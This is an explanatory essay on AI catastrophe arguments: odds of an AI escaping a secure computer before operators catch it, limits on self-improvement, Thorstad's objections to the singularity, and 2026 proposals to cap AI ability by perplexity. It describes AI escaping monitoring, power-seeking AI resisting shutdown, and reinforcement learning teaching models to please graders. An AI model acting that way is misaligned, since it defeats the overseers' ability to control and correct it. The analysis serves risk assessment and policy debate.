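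Sometimes the danger depends on a single contest, such as whether an AI can escape from a secure computer before its operators catch it and shut it down for good. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the AI caught, an AI that keeps trying will eventually escape with probability 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. An AI twice as good at escaping and half as likely to be caught would have a 44% chance. If the operators instead raised their chance of catching the original AI to 20% per attempt, its chance of escaping would fall to about 5%. Better monitoring can offset a good deal of extra ability, as long as the AI doesn't learn to evade it.

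### Where self-improvement might stop

The time people have to build such defences depends on how quickly AI improves. Many arguments for a large and sudden lead rely on AI systems designing better AI systems. Ord lists six places where this process might stop.

| Limit | Why improvement might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner needs experiments and can't predict everything |
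| Available resources | The solar system has only one star, and spreading to others is slow |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computation |
| Training data | The available data leave out a lot, especially what people can't put into words |
| The starting system | Limitations of the first AI may halt progress before any other limit does |

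Ord thinks self-improvement could stop well below the first of these limits, although people who discuss it sometimes assume it would reach that limit and produce a perfectly rational machine. But Carlsmith's argument only requires self-improvement to continue until AI beats the best humans at a few important tasks, and all six limits could lie above that level.

Each round of improvement also takes time. In a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Speed becomes infinite after four years. If no round can take less than three months, speed never becomes infinite, but it eventually grows 16-fold every year.

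Ord warns that progress could be dangerous even without such an explosion. If AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. A company three months ahead of its rivals would then have the equivalent of a two-and-a-half-year lead today, and society would have much less time to notice and fix problems.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) raises five objections to the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

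One of Thorstad's objections is that a claim as extraordinary as explosive growth in intelligence needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. This is a good reason to distrust curves that rise to infinity, but growth could slow long before that point and still leave AI well above human ability.

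Good ideas also become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold, or about 14% with each doubling. But if AI did the research and each doubling let it do twice as much, its research capacity would grow faster than the research needed. Ord describes models in which growth speeds up or slows down depending on which of the two rises faster. An increase of 14% per doubling makes a speed-up more likely, but only if extra researchers are nearly as productive as the existing ones and don't have to wait for experiments or factories.

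Thorstad points out that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. This rules out an explosion for as long as the bottleneck lasts, but Ord considers a tenfold speed-up dangerous.

Thorstad adds that physical constraints will slow growth, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. The limit need not be close to human ability, though, because a data centre can already use far more power than a brain.

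His last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. In chess and Go, the gains are linear in Elo but exponential in the odds of winning. The objection is stronger for weather forecasting, because an extra day of warning is still only one day, however much computation it took.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for predicting sustained growth from a single example, the large effect of Alan Turing's ability on early computing. Ord agrees that measurements over a short period can't show that growth will explode, but adds that they can't rule it out either.

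Thorstad's objections weaken Carlsmith's argument much less, because it doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Thorstad says such arguments face three other difficulties. Slower progress gives people and rival AI systems more time to respond. Less powerful systems may not be able to cause an existential catastrophe, given that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not cause one. And if the danger is distant, work on today's technology may prove irrelevant.

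The second of these is the most serious, because Carlsmith has to explain how hacking, money and influence would add up to permanent control. Part of his answer is that an AI seeking power would actively resist attempts to stop it, unlike nuclear contamination. That explains why recovery might be harder, but not how the AI would gain control. The worry about distance has weakened considerably since 2024, because the companies building these systems are now proposing limits themselves.

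### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

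Altman and Brockman think a very large gap between AI and human ability could be dangerous even if the AI has good aims, whereas most arguments for catastrophe require a conflict of aims. They warn that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n word fragments that actually come next, then

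log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

Suppose the model gives three fragments probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%. The log-perplexity is 0.84 and the perplexity is e^0.84, or about 2.3 (lower is better). The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely fragments each time.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He regards modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code between the main stage of training and later stages. The first two scores in the table come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

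| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Scores have recently improved much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. But the data cover only 13 models, few of them recent.

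Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls log-perplexity, or "loss", an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his figures, which compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's own index of general ability.

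| Model | Loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different ability, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less able. Kaplan also objects to a limit on loss because companies could change their score by adjusting the training or the format of the test, and because the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can, for example, teach a model to satisfy whoever grades it instead of doing what people want.

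Scores from different companies aren't comparable either, because each company uses its own code. Davidmanheim (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide words into more fragments. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 2. If one splits the word into two fragments and the other into three, their losses per fragment are 1 and 0.67, and only the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem but wouldn't resolve Kaplan's objections.

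Perplexity also doesn't measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. In 2022, Redwood Research found that people were worse than even small language models at guessing the next fragment of a text. Machines had therefore passed people on this measure while still being much worse than them at most jobs. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how much ability each further reduction would bring.

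These are strong objections to a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. Kaplan wants to track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

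A limit on each system's ability would still let companies run as many copies as they could afford and reach the limit as fast as they could. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. If a round of improvement takes three months, the wait makes it only about 15% longer. If AI ever cut a round to three days, the wait would make it nearly six times as long and limit Anthropic to about 21 rounds a year.
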